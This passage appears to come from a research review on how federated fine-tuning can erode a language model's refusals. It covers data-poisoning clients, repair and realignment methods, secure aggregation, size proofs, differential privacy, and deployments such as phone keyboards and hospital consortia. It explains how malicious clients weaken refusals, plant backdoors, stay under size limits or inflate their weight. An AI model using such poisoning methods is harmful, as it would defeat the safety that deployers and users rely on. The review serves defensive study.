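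According to the abstract, repair "significantly sacrifices the model accuracy on the target task". That is misleading, because the target task in this run was medical questions, and accuracy on those fell only slightly. The large drop was in mathematics, which no client had trained on. Accuracy in mathematics had already begun to fall during medical training, and the safety rounds made the fall much steeper.

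Ye and colleagues report that repair did not significantly reduce helpfulness. The two results are compatible because Ye and colleagues relied mainly on MT-Bench, a general benchmark on which a model's score could change little even if it lost much of its accuracy in mathematics. Their starting model, Llama-2-7B, also probably had little mathematical ability to lose.

Ye and colleagues' closest test to Li and colleagues' study used a federation whose honest clients held programming exercises. After repair with examples from another model, success on HumanEval rose from 14.63% to 17.68%, slightly above the 17.07% without an attack. The clients' training had included programming, as it had included medicine in Li and colleagues' study, so both results suggest that a recently trained skill can largely survive repair. Ye and colleagues did not separately test a skill the clients had not trained.

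The repair data differed too. Ye and colleagues mixed ordinary instructions with the safety examples to protect helpfulness, whereas Li and colleagues used only safety conversations. Li and colleagues also trained at a high learning rate, which could have damaged unrelated skills. Repeating their repair with some mathematics in the training data would show how much of the loss is avoidable.

Even Ye and colleagues' repairs lowered some MT-Bench scores. With examples from the model itself, the score fell from 4.14 to 3.73 in the federation with LMSYS-Chat and BeaverTails. With examples from another model, scores fell in all three WildChat federations.

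Changing a model's weights to restore safety can damage what the model learned in fine-tuning. *HyperSafe* (2026) therefore proposes leaving the weights unchanged and adding a side network that adapts to a particular fine-tuned model and restores safety while the model is answering. A federation would need to attach this network either to the new global model after every round or only to the final one.

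### SafeLM's claims

*SafeLM* (Mohammad and Bayazıt, 2026) makes a much broader claim about protecting federated models. It combines encryption, compressed updates, robust aggregation and checks on the model's answers, and reports 98.0% accuracy in detecting harmful content.

That accuracy was measured on network traffic, not harmful replies. The dataset, CIC-IDS2017, has classes that include port scans and floods of traffic meant to overload a server. Mohammad and Bayazıt say they adapted the data to instruction-following but do not explain how. The best detector was a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, and not a language model.

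The detailed results are also inconsistent. The test set reportedly has 1,000 examples of each of seven classes, but the detected and missed examples for one class add up to only 906. Correct detections total 6,556 out of 7,000, or 93.7%, not 98.0%.

Mohammad and Bayazıt label their curves of accuracy over training rounds as simulated, and they used only synthetic data to test whether an attacker could reconstruct training data. They present their results on factual questions and altered language tests as measurements of an unnamed 7-billion-parameter model. For instance, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 31.2% with ordinary fine-tuning to 46.1% with SafeLM. They did not test whether the model refuses harmful requests.

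SafeLM's design also has technical problems. The server decrypts only the sum of the clients' updates, but the robust rule then takes the median of the separate updates, which the server does not have. The claimed 32-fold saving in communication comes from reducing each 32-bit number to one bit, but the method then encrypts each bit separately with a 2,048-bit key. The result is about 4,096 bits, 128 times the size of the original number. The paper measures encryption time for only 35 parameters, while a LoRA adapter for a model of this size can have tens of millions. SafeLM therefore provides no evidence that a federated model can keep refusing harmful requests.

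### If federated training resumes

Ye et al. and Li et al. both stopped training after the repair, so neither study shows how long it would last. If the same malicious clients returned, refusals would decline as they did the first time, under the linear model. Removing those clients first would help, but a server that could identify them would have little need for the repair.

Evidence from related settings suggests caution. *Safety Anchor* (2026) reports that existing defences collapsed under persistent fine-tuning in centralised training on a mixture of ordinary and harmful examples. A federation's safety can also change sharply between tasks. In *Safe-FCL*, Ma, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained a federation of ten clients, three of them malicious, on four tasks in succession. Under the step version of Tao and colleagues' update filter, the MD-Judge score on the first task was 96.04 after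 the second task, 43.12 after the third and 94.17 after the fourth, so a server that checked only the final model would have missed the drop in safety.

Noh and Baek's study appears to be the only federated test of repeating the repair in every round. Their clients continued to train on unacceptable replies for 50 rounds, yet the final model gave harmless replies to 96% of the AdvBench requests. The closest centralised equivalent is Lisa, which *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* describes as alternating between the user's task and safety data. Unlike Noh and Baek's method, Lisa also penalises large parameter changes.

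A little repair in each round could be enough. Suppose the clients remove a tenth of the model's refusals in every round, and the server then closes half of the gap to full refusal. The refusal rate settles at 91% after each repair and 82% just before the next one. If the server closes only a fifth of the gap, the rate after each repair settles at 71%.

Repair in every round matters most when clients use the global model between rounds, as they might on phones. If nobody uses the model until training ends, a single repair at the end could be just as safe and take much less computation. Noh and Baek did not compare the two schedules, score the model just before each repair, or measure how well it learned the clients' own task. The server took 50 steps for every 25 a client took, so the repairs could have undone some of what the model learned from the clients.

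*On-Policy Distillation for LLM Safety* (2026) warns that many realignment methods restore safety only when prompts use the same chat template (the fixed text around each user's message) as the attack. Its own method was less sensitive to template changes but still affected by them. A server operator without access to clients' data may not know which templates the clients use, and so would need to test the repaired model with several.

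*The Art of (Mis)alignment* found that realignment with LoRA sometimes made models less safe when their safeguards were still strong. A server that repairs the model in every round should therefore test refusals before and after each repair, and keep the earlier version if the repair made the model worse.

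## What privacy protections hide from the server

Keeping training examples on the client does not fully protect them. *RoFL* (Lycklama, Burkhalter and colleagues, 2021) cites attacks that reconstruct a client's data from the gradients it sends. Secure aggregation therefore hides each client's update from the server, and differential privacy limits what the trained model reveals about any one client. But hiding the updates also prevents the server from checking each one for harm.

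### Masks that cancel in the sum

Secure aggregation hides each update by adding random numbers that cancel out when the server sums the updates. In SecAgg, which *DisAgg* (2026) calls the first practical protocol of this kind, every pair of clients agrees on a secret mask, which one client adds to its update and the other subtracts.

Suppose three clients each have a one-number update: 4, 7 and 2. Clients 1 and 2 share the mask 38, clients 1 and 3 share 81, and clients 2 and 3 share 55. All sums wrap round at 100, so 123 becomes 23 and −134 becomes 66.

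| Client | Update | Masks | Number sent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | +38 + 81 | 23 |
| 2 | 7 | −38 + 55 | 24 |
| 3 | 2 | −81 − 55 | 66 |
| Sum | 13 | 0 | 113, which becomes 13 |

The server learns only that the updates add up to 13, because a random mask makes every number from 0 to 99 equally likely, whatever the client's update was. A real update has millions of numbers, so each pair of clients generates its masks from a short shared seed. To get FedAvg's weighted average, each client multiplies its update by its number of examples before masking it, and the server divides the sum by the total number of examples.

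If client 3 loses its connection, the masks 81 and 55 stay in the sum. The clients therefore exchange pieces of their secrets in advance, so that those still connected can help the server rebuild the missing masks. But if client 3 is only slow, and its 66 arrives after the server has rebuilt its masks, the server could work out the 2. *LightSecAgg* (2021) explains that each client adds a second, private mask to prevent this.

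The protection also depends on the other clients keeping their updates from the server. If clients 1 and 2 shared theirs, the server could subtract them from the sum and obtain client 3's. Ye and colleagues drew only three clients per round, so in a federation like theirs, two dishonest clients and a dishonest server could expose the third client's update.

### Defences that need separate updates

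Secure aggregation shows the server only the sum of the clients' updates, so the server cannot run defenses that depend on individual updates. It cannot compute a median, for example, because a sum of 13 could come from 4, 7 and 2, whose median is 4, or from 40, −30 and 3, whose median is 3. It also cannot run Krum, which needs the distances between updates, FoolsGold, which needs their similarities, or the classifier that Tao and colleagues propose, which has to score each client's update. Clients could in principle compute these defenses jointly under encryption, but Lycklama and colleagues consider the overhead prohibitive.

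For refusals, the main loss is the classifier, since the robust rules mostly failed anyway.

In one special case, the server can find the median of the clients' updates from their sum alone. SafeLM, by Mohammad and Bayazıt, reduces every number in an update to +1 or −1. If five clients' numbers add up to 1, three of them must be +1 and two −1, so the median is +1. This median is only a majority vote on the direction of each change. A malicious client could also encrypt 50 instead of 1, unless it had to prove that its number was +1 or −1.

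A server could instead divide the clients into groups, run secure aggregation within each group and compare the group sums. Larger groups reveal less about each member but also dilute a harmful update more. Malicious clients may also end up in every group, leaving no clean group for comparison. If the server randomly split Li and colleagues' fifteen clients, three of them malicious, into three groups of five, this would happen 27% of the time.

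The server still receives the global model, so it can test refusals after every round. *SAFELearning* (2021) warns that simple validation may miss an attack under secure aggregation, because the server may not have validation data. Missing data is less of a problem for testing refusals than for detecting backdoors, because anyone can download the harmful prompts in AdvBench, while only the attacker knows a backdoor's trigger.

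A failed test would not identify the client responsible. The server knows which clients took part in each round, so it could check whether refusals tend to fall when a particular client takes part. This might take many rounds if safety scores are noisy and several clients are malicious. Meanwhile, the server could return to an earlier version of the model or realign the current one, neither of which requires any client's update.

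### Proving that a hidden update is small

Masks also keep the server from seeing when a client sends an extremely large update. If the server simply sums the updates, a client that multiplies its update by 100 has the influence of 100 clients. Several protocols therefore require clients to prove that their hidden updates are within a size limit.

In RoFL, the client sends a commitment to each number in its update, which hides the number from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. The client also sends a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the committed numbers satisfy a condition without revealing them. The condition can be that every number lies within a set range, or that the update's length (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers) is below a limit B. If the proof fails, the server discards the update and flags the client.

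Other protocols differ in cost and in whom they trust:

- *PINE* (2023) splits each update among several servers, which learn only the total and that each update obeys the limit. Lycklama and colleagues argue that servers that can be trusted not to collude are hard to find in practice.
- *Secure and Verifiable Data Collaboration with Low-Cost Zero-Knowledge Proofs* (2023) uses a cheaper, probabilistic check. An update over the limit can sometimes pass, with a probability that the protocol bounds.
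- *Armadillo* (2025) describes an approximate proof that accepts updates whose largest number is below one bound and rejects those above a higher bound. An update between the two may pass, so the approximate proof is not sufficient alone.
- *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* (2026) has clients commit to the length of the update separately from its direction. It also suggests group signatures to stop one client from submitting several updates.

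None of these proofs shows how an update would change the model's behavior. An update and its exact opposite have the same length, so a client that strengthens refusals and one that removes them can pass the same check. The malicious clients in the language-model simulations trained normally, so their updates were probably about as long as honest ones and would have passed.

Lycklama and colleagues tested limits on update size with two small image classifiers. The first was trained by 3,383 clients holding handwritten digits, and the server drew 30 clients per round. The second was trained by 100 clients holding CIFAR-10 images, and the server drew 40 per round. One malicious client could plant a backdoor in a single round by multiplying its update by 30 for the first classifier or 100 for the second, unless a suitable limit was in place.

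A limit also stopped one malicious client that took part in every round, but only if the backdoor involved common kinds of image. When the images were rare, honest clients had few similar ones, so their training did little to correct the model and the attack slowly succeeded. The backdoor worked on half of the target images after 75 rounds in the digit federation and 500 in the CIFAR-10 federation.

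Harmful requests probably resemble those rare images when the honest clients hold only medical questions or mathematics. Training on such data doesn't teach the model to refuse, so a persistent attacker could stay within the limit and still gradually weaken its refusals. Even with common digits, the backdoor worked more than half the time once 26.7% of the clients in each round were malicious. That share is close to the 20% and 30% used in the main language-model attacks.

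Proofs for a language model would also require clients to send much more data. At one commitment per parameter and a typical 32 bytes per commitment, a client training Li and colleagues' 40-million-parameter adapter would send about 1.3 gigabytes of commitments per round, eight times the size of the adapter stored as 32-bit numbers.

A proof could in principle cover more than an update's size. For example, a client might prove that its hidden update scores below the threshold of Tao and colleagues' classifier. But the client would need the classifier's weights to construct an ordinary proof of this kind, and an attacker with those weights could adjust its update until it passed.

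### Clipping, averaging and noise

Differential privacy limits how much any one client can change the outcome of training. Take two datasets that are identical except that one includes a certain client's data and the other does not. Training satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy at the level of clients if, for every such pair and every set M of possible models,

Pr(model in M, with the client) ≤ e^ε · Pr(model in M, without the client) + δ,

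and the same holds with the two datasets exchanged. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and δ is a tiny allowance for failure.

*Learning Differentially Private Recurrent Language Models* (McMahan, Ramage and colleagues, 2017) adapted FedAvg to meet this definition. *DP-LAC* (2026), a paper on federated fine-tuning of language models, calls the resulting algorithm the usual choice. With equally weighted clients, a round works as follows.

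1. The server selects each client independently with the same probability, so that it expects n clients.
2. Each selected client trains and clips its update Δ, replacing it with Δ · min(1, C/‖Δ‖). An update longer than C shrinks to length C, and a shorter one stays the same.
3. The server adds the clipped updates and divides by n.
4. The server adds random noise with standard deviation zC/n to every parameter, where z sets the strength of the noise.

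Clipping limits one client's influence on the average. Because the server divides by the fixed number n, adding or removing client k changes the average by Δₖ/n, which has length at most C/n. With C = 1 and n = 100, adding or removing one client moves the average by at most 0.01 per round. Replacing an honest update with its opposite could move it by 0.02.

These contributions can add up. If the malicious client takes part in all T rounds and always pushes in the same direction, its total contribution is at most TC/n, or 1 after 100 rounds. That is as far as all 100 clients together could move the model in one round. If the server instead selected about 100 of 1,000 clients each round, the malicious client would take part in about ten of the 100 rounds and contribute at most about 0.1. The bound covers only direct contributions. Other clients train from the altered model, and their training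 could amplify or reverse the change.

Clipping does little against a large group of attackers. Twenty malicious clients out of 100 can still move the average by 0.2 per round, as any 20 clients could. Clipping only stops them from gaining more influence by scaling up their updates.

By definition, differential privacy also limits how much one client can raise the chance that training produces a model that fails a refusal test. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues report ε = 4.634 for one model, which means that adding a client can multiply this chance by at most e^4.634, or about 103. If the chance were 0.1% without the client, it could be at most 10.3% with the client. With ε = 1.152, their estimate for a dataset of 100 million users, the limit would be 0.32%. For ten malicious clients, however, ε grows tenfold and the limit exceeds 100%, so it no longer provides any guarantee.

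This guarantee assumes that every client clips its update, but in the published algorithm clients do the clipping themselves, and a malicious client could skip it. A server that sees the updates can clip them itself. Under secure aggregation, the server can't see individual updates, so it would need each client to prove that its update is within the size limit. This is the most useful way for such proofs to help protect refusals.

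Because of the noise, client-level privacy is much easier to achieve in a large federation. McMahan, Ramage and colleagues trained a small next-word model on data from 763,430 users. With about 5,000 users selected per round, the private model reached 17.49% accuracy, compared with 17.62% without privacy. It needed roughly 60 times the computation, because the model without privacy used only 100 users per round.

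Ten hospitals would be too few to hide the noise this way. With C = 1, z = 1 and n = 10, a LoRA adapter with 40 million parameters would receive noise of length about 632 each round, while the average update would have length at most 1. With 5,000 clients, the noise would have length about 1.3. The noise is random, so it partly cancels over rounds, but hospitals would probably prefer to protect individual records instead. That weaker form of privacy limits the influence of a single record but sets no comparable limit on a malicious hospital that controls thousands of them.

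### Effects on refusals

No one appears to have published measurements of how clipping and noise during federated fine-tuning affect a language model's refusals. The closest results concern other effects of privacy or noise.

*The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) reports that private training significantly hinders models from learning new facts and shifts their output towards false statements. *Improved Algorithms for Differentially Private Language Model Alignment* (2025) examines how the strength of privacy affects performance when the alignment data are private, not whether existing refusals survive private training on other data. *Noise Injection Systemically Degrades Large Language Model Safety Guardrails* (2025) adds noise to a finished model's internal signals while it answers, rather than to the updates during training.

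Theory gives reasons to expect both harm and benefit. Under the approximation ½ΔθᵀFΔθ for damage to refusals, independent noise over T rounds adds on average

½T(zC/n)² tr(F),

where tr(F) is the model's total sensitivity across all parameters. This damage grows with the number of rounds and falls with the square of the number of clients. Clipping works in the opposite direction, because shorter updates keep the model closer to its aligned starting point. If noise hinders the learning of new facts, it might also hinder the learning of harmful answers. Lycklama and colleagues likewise expect noise to help against attacks on rare inputs, but did not test it.

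Researchers could test this by running the same federation without protection, with clipping alone, and with both clipping and noise, then comparing refusals at equal task accuracy.

### Private data still leak

Federations that accept weaker safety checks in exchange for privacy get only partial privacy. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) showed in *Can Federated Learning Safeguard Private Data in LLM Training?* that a client can extract other clients' data from the global model. Secure aggregation cannot prevent this attack, because the attacker needs only the model the server sends to every client.

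The experiments used models of 1 to 13 billion parameters, fine-tuned in federations of four clients for 60 rounds, with each training example used only once. The main experiments used emails from the collapsed energy company Enron as training data. When the attacker asked a model to write freely, about 10% of the generated texts were more than 90% similar to a training example.

In a second test, the attacker already had the first 80% of an email and asked the model to complete it. By the last ten rounds, the 8-billion-parameter Llama model reproduced 1.5% of the endings almost exactly, and the 13-billion-parameter model reproduced 2.0%. Having most of an email gives the attacker a considerable advantage, but a former correspondent might have that much of the text.

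The researchers also checked by hand for names, dates, phone numbers, email addresses and web links. In the best 30% of reconstructions from the 8-billion-parameter model, 44 of 118 such details were correct after 60 rounds, compared with 14 of 84 after three rounds. The rate across all reconstructions is presumably lower.

The attacker could also compare the global models from two successive rounds to see which words had become more probable, then favour those words when generating text. According to the results section, this increased leakage by 13.4% for the 8-billion-parameter model in the completion test, although the introduction gives 21.4%.

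Adding noise for differential privacy reduced leakage but also made the models learn less. Starting from a safety-aligned model also reduced leakage but did not eliminate it. If this was partly because aligned models tend to refuse requests, federated fine-tuning that removes this tendency could also reduce privacy. This is a conjecture, because Guo, Liu and colleagues did not measure refusals.

### Which defences remain possible

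The table lists what each defence needs. "Trust" here means that the defence fails if that party does not do its part.

| Defence | What it must see | Possible under secure aggregation? | Whom it trusts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median, Krum, DnC, clipped clustering | Each client's update | No | The server and most clients |
| FoolsGold | Each client's update | No | The server |
| Update classifier, client version | Each client's finished update | No | The server |
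| Update classifier, shadow version | Each client's updates to a second adapter | Only if clients reveal those updates | The server and every client |
| Size limit with proofs | A proof about each hidden update | Yes | The server, to check the proofs |
| Clipping and noise | Each update, or only the sum if clients clip | Yes | The server, and clients unless they prove the size |
| Filtering harmful examples | The client's own examples | Yes | Every client |
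| Averaging with the starting model, SafeMERGE, AlignMerge | The average update | Yes | The server |
| Testing the global model | The global model | Yes | The server |
| Realigning the global model | The global model and safety examples | Yes | The server |

The shadow adapter trains on the same private data as the main one, so revealing its updates would undo much of the protection that secure aggregation provides.

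Clients can also test the global model, because they receive it in every round. A hospital, for example, could run its own refusal tests and leave the federation if the scores fell.

### Harms that disappear in an average

Testing the global model can still miss damage that affects only a few clients. *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* (Oh and Bui, 2026) describes six kinds of failure that federated learning makes hard to detect. They include uneven performance across clients, overconfidence, and "alignment erosion", the gradual loss of safety behaviour while task accuracy stays high. The paper offers an argument and a review of benchmarks, but no new measurements of models.

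In personalisation, each client adapts the model to its own data and uses the result. The server cannot test this model unless the client shares it. Even when the server has a score for every group of users, the overall average can hide a serious failure in one group. Suppose a test has 1,000 harmful requests, 20 of them in Portuguese, and the model answers 5% of the requests in every language harmfully. If the rate for Portuguese rises to 60%, the overall rate rises only to 6.1%. A server operator who looked only at the overall rate would probably dismiss such a small change as random variation.

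A loss of half a point per round would also look like noise, but would add up to 50 points after 100 rounds. The server should compare each model with the aligned starting model, not just the previous one, and report results by language and topic.

Oh and Bui reviewed six federated benchmarks and six centralised ones. Only one of the federated benchmarks, FedLLM-Bench, covers alignment erosion, and only partly, while four of the centralised ones, including JailbreakBench, measure it directly. They acknowledge that the ratings involve judgement. They also argue that centralised safety benchmarks need a kind of model access that federated privacy rules out. This is true of personalised models that stay with the client, but the server has the global model and can test it with JailbreakBench, as Li and colleagues did.

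Secure aggregation could help monitor personalised models. Each client could run a standard refusal test and report its score as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking its range, such as "under 5% harmful" or "5% to 20%". The server would learn from the masked sum how many clients fell into each range, but not which ones. These counts would show that a few clients were badly affected, which an average would hide, although a malicious client could falsely report a good score.

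## Where language models are trained this way, and what has been observed

In the simulations that measured refusals, clients fine-tuned chat models, or base models on chat logs, without sharing their data. Most of the real systems described below differ from this setup. Phone keyboards use small models that never refuse anything, and the large volunteer networks pretrain models that have no safety alignment yet. A hospital project still at the research stage matches the simulations most closely.

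### Keyboards

Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) report in *Toward provably private learning from federated data* that Google has used federated learning for Android features such as next-word prediction, emoji suggestions and smart replies, and that Apple has used it for its QuickType keyboard and Siri's speech recognition. The system they describe now trains models for Gboard, Google's Android keyboard. The models it has trained so far have at most 10 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of the smallest chat model in the federated safety studies. In Gboard, a language model proposes candidate words and then helps rank them, but it doesn't answer requests and so has no refusal behavior that training could weaken.

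In Google's older system, phones trained the model themselves. A Japanese model went through 3,000 rounds of training in 38 days, with 6,500 phones in each round. Of the 35.5 million phones available at some point, 8.5 million contributed.

In the new system, phones no longer train models but encrypt their training data and upload it to a server. The server can decrypt the data only inside a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area of a computer that its operator cannot look into. Only programs that Google listed in a public log before the upload can process the data there. Google still calls this federated learning, under a definition it proposed in 2024 that depends on who controls the data rather than where training happens. For the Japanese model, the server collected 17.8 million uploads in about six days and used all of them.

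An attacker would need to control very many phones to have much influence on such a model. One English model trained on 11.8 million uploads, and no phone's data appeared in more than 3 of its first 5,000 rounds. An attacker would need about 118,000 phones to supply 1% of the training data. Even 1% is far below the malicious share in any of the simulations that trained clients on harmful answers.

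The TEE could also ease the conflict between privacy and safety checks. A program inside the TEE can read each person's data, so it could remove harmful examples or score individual updates without revealing them to Google. Daly and colleagues also let the operator load private settings while the program runs, which could keep a classifier's weights secret from attackers. These uses are extrapolations from the design. Applying them to a chat model would be harder, because training much larger models efficiently may require graphics cards inside the TEE, and current TEEs have known security weaknesses.

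One privacy rule would make repair harder. If the program releases a model every ten rounds and crashes in round 206, it can restart from the state it saved after any of rounds 200 to 205, but not from an earlier one, because releasing a second model for the same round could reveal more about the data. An operator who discovered a loss of refusals at round 200 could therefore not use this mechanism to resume training from round 150, but could still use the model released after that round.

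Before release, Google compares keyboard models on real phones. In one test with 3.5 million phones in each group, a model from the new system did about as well as the existing one on typing speed and how often people changed the suggested words. These tests suit a keyboard, but a chat model could pass similar tests of usefulness even after it stopped refusing harmful requests.

### Hospitals and firms

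A Yale-led group has adapted aligned chat models to clinical notes. In *Toward Federated Large Language Models in Medicine*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained LoRA adapters for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a distilled DeepSeek model of the same size. The models learned to find mentions of medical problems, treatments, tests and drugs, and to identify the relations between them.

The main experiments treated two or three existing datasets as separate hospitals, and a test of scaling simulated up to ten sites. No group of hospitals trained these models together. The "real-world case study" mentioned in the abstract used 291 sentences from four patient records in the Yale New Haven Health system to imitate a new hospital with little labelled data.

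On notes from intensive care, federated training raised Llama's score for finding the right terms from 0.345 to 0.850, where 1 is perfect. The same model scored 0.856 when trained on the pooled data.

The central gap in the evidence on harmless data is the lack of a direct comparison between centralised and federated training. The Yale-led group's models could help to fill it, because the group trained models both ways, but it evaluated them by how accurately they extracted information. Anyone with the saved models could test them on a standard list of harmful requests in an afternoon. The result might not apply to a medical chatbot, because extraction produces short, highly structured answers.

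A real hospital consortium would probably know all its members. This makes a deliberate attack less likely, although an outsider could still break into a member's computers. Vetting members doesn't catch harmful examples that a hospital has overlooked, or prevent harmless records from weakening the model's refusals. A consortium's main advantage is that its members can agree in advance who will test the model before any hospital uses it, and what they will test it on.

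Firms also form federations, but not always to train language models. Daly and colleagues mention banking partners that used NVIDIA FLARE to train fraud detectors on their combined data. A fraud detector labels payments and has no refusal behavior.

### Software frameworks

NVIDIA FLARE, Flower, FATE-LLM and OpenFedLLM are software frameworks for running a federation. They make federated fine-tuning technically feasible for many organisations, but their availability is not evidence of how many have put a federated chat model into use.

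In *Democratizing LLM Training with the Edge*, Luo, Cai and colleagues (2026) describe Flower as perhaps the largest open-source project of this kind. They have built their own system for universities. University firewalls usually block incoming connections, so each university contacts the cloud server at regular intervals, for example every ten minutes. The first trials pretrained GPT-2 Medium and a 1-billion-parameter Llama model at several university sites.

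The same framework can pretrain a new model or fine-tune an existing one with LoRA. The risk that training weakens a model's refusals therefore depends much more on the starting model and the data than on the framework. Luo and colleagues list federated alignment as an open problem.

### Data centres that synchronise infrequently

A company may want to train one model on graphics cards in several regions, but the connections between them are too slow to share updates after every training step. A common solution is DiLoCo, which *GeoMesh* (Shin, Park et al., 2026) describes in detail. DiLoCo works much like FedAvg, with each worker taking a fixed number of local steps, such as 50, between averages.

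Unlike FedAvg, DiLoCo applies the average change through a second optimiser with momentum, which carries part of each round's change into later rounds. With a momentum of 0.9, for example, a single change eventually moves the model ten times as far as it would without momentum, unless the step size is smaller. If a federation used this method for fine-tuning, a harmful update would keep affecting the model for several rounds after the malicious client left.

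GeoMesh is a research system. The tests that motivated it used a 150-million-parameter model on four graphics cards in a single data centre, with the connections between the cards artificially slowed. DiLoCo spent 65.8% of the running time on synchronisation, even though it exchanged updates only every 50 steps. GeoMesh reduces the traffic by sending only the sign of each change, the average size of the changes in each block of parameters, and the amount of text the worker has processed.

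The worker reports the last number itself, and that number determines the worker's weight in the average. This is not a problem if one company owns every worker. In an open federation, a malicious client could gain influence by claiming to have processed more text than it did, and a client in FedAvg could inflate its example count in the same way. The university system avoids this by giving every client equal weight.

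Training across data centres with a single owner also avoids most of the other difficulties of federated learning. The owner can read all the training data, control every worker and test the model at any time. Ordinary fine-tuning could still weaken the model's refusals, but the owner could find out why much more easily.

### Open networks of volunteers

The largest models trained over the internet were trained on networks of separate contributors who provide computing power. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) gives the figures for INTELLECT-1 and Covenant-72B, and *Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) gives those for Pluralis-8B.

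| Model | Parameters | Contributors | How often copies are averaged | Who could join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | Up to 14 machines at a time | Every 100 steps | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | At least 70 in total, about 17 per round | Every 30 steps | Anyone with suitable hardware |
| Pluralis-8B | 8.6 billion | 330 machines over 40 days | Every 20 steps, 5% of the parameters at a time | Anyone who passed the admission checks |

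Some contributors are volunteers only in a loose sense. Covenant-72B's contributors earned rewards through a blockchain, and each needed at least eight Nvidia B200 cards, which are data-centre hardware. Most of Pluralis-8B's contributors used consumer graphics cards.

These networks pretrained their models on public text. A model at this stage has not yet been trained to refuse harmful requests, so the attack success rates in the federated safety studies do not apply to pretraining. Malicious contributors could still damage a model in other ways, such as by planting a backdoor that survives later training.

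Public data also make contributors easier to check. For Covenant-72B, a validator applied a contributor's update to the model and measured whether the model then predicted small samples of text better. Each contributor had to train on assigned text, and received a negative score if its update helped more on other text than on the assigned text. This discouraged contributors from copying one another's updates. The validator checked only some of the contributors this way in each round and kept a running ranking. On average, 24.4 contributors submitted updates per round and 16.9 of them counted.

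A federation that fine-tunes an aligned model could use a similar test for refusals. The server would apply each update separately, measure the error on a set of example refusals, and reject updates that raised it too much. Unlike the robust aggregation rules, this would measure the effect on refusals directly. But the server would need to see each update, which secure aggregation prevents. Updates from honest clients can also weaken refusals, so a strict limit might exclude useful clients, while a loose one would let small reductions in refusals accumulate.

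Contributors to the Pluralis-8B run could not choose training examples. The system divided the model into seven consecutive parts, and each contributor's machine held only one. Each machine received intermediate results from the part before it, did its share of the calculation and passed the results on through a coordinating program. To attack the model, a malicious contributor would have had to return false results or parameters, and the federated safety studies did not test such attacks.

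Pluralis Research, the company behind the run, controlled who could join, although Avraham and colleagues call the run "permissionless". The company's server checked who owned each machine, the machine's hardware and connection, and whether it ran an unmodified copy of the software. Pluralis's own machines handled the first and last parts of the model and did all the averaging. It could also expel contributors by not renewing their credentials.

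Splitting the model this way would make safety testing harder if such a network were later used for alignment. A contributor that holds one of the seven parts cannot test the model alone, as a hospital in an ordinary federation can, so testers would have to send refusal-test prompts through the entire network.

### From pretraining to a chat model

Pretraining and alignment can overlap. In the final phase of Covenant-72B's pretraining, about 27% of the text was instructions and answers. If these included refusals, the model may have begun learning to refuse before pretraining ended.

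Lidin and colleagues then fine-tuned the model outside the network to produce Covenant-72B-Chat, so contributors had no direct part in the stage when a model normally learns to refuse harmful requests. The chat model's safety depends mostly on this stage, as it would if the model had been pretrained in a single data centre.

The 13 benchmarks used to test Covenant-72B-Chat cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction-following, but none measures whether a model refuses harmful requests. The model scored 64.7% on IFEval, which tests how precisely a model follows instructions, compared with 40.7% for LLaMA-2-70B-Chat. This result can't replace a refusal test, because a model that follows instructions well may also follow harmful ones.

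### Incidents, audits and missing records

None of the evaluations described in this section measured refusals, so they cannot show whether federated training has made a model in use less safe. A good score on another task is only weak evidence of safety, as the attacked MedQA federation showed.

A lack of reported incidents would not be good evidence of safety either. For an incident to become public, someone has to make a harmful request, notice that the model should have refused it, and trace the failure to federated training. Doctors who use a model to extract drug names from notes would rarely make such a request. A private consortium that found the problem in its own tests might fix it without telling anyone.

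Existing audit tools mostly check the training process. Google's public log lets outsiders inspect the programs that may process people's data, but a correctly run program can still produce an unsafe model. Pluralis publishes the training loss and benchmark scores during a run, and its operators get an alert if the loss starts to diverge. They could add a refusal rate to the same display once a model has been aligned.

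Outsiders could start by testing Covenant-72B, whose developers have released the final chat model, along with intermediate and final versions from pretraining, under an open licence. Giving each version the same harmful requests would show when refusals first appeared and how reliable they are in the chat model, but not how well refusals persist when many clients fine-tune a model that already has them. For that, a hospital consortium or similar group would need to save its global model at regular intervals, test each version and publish the scores.
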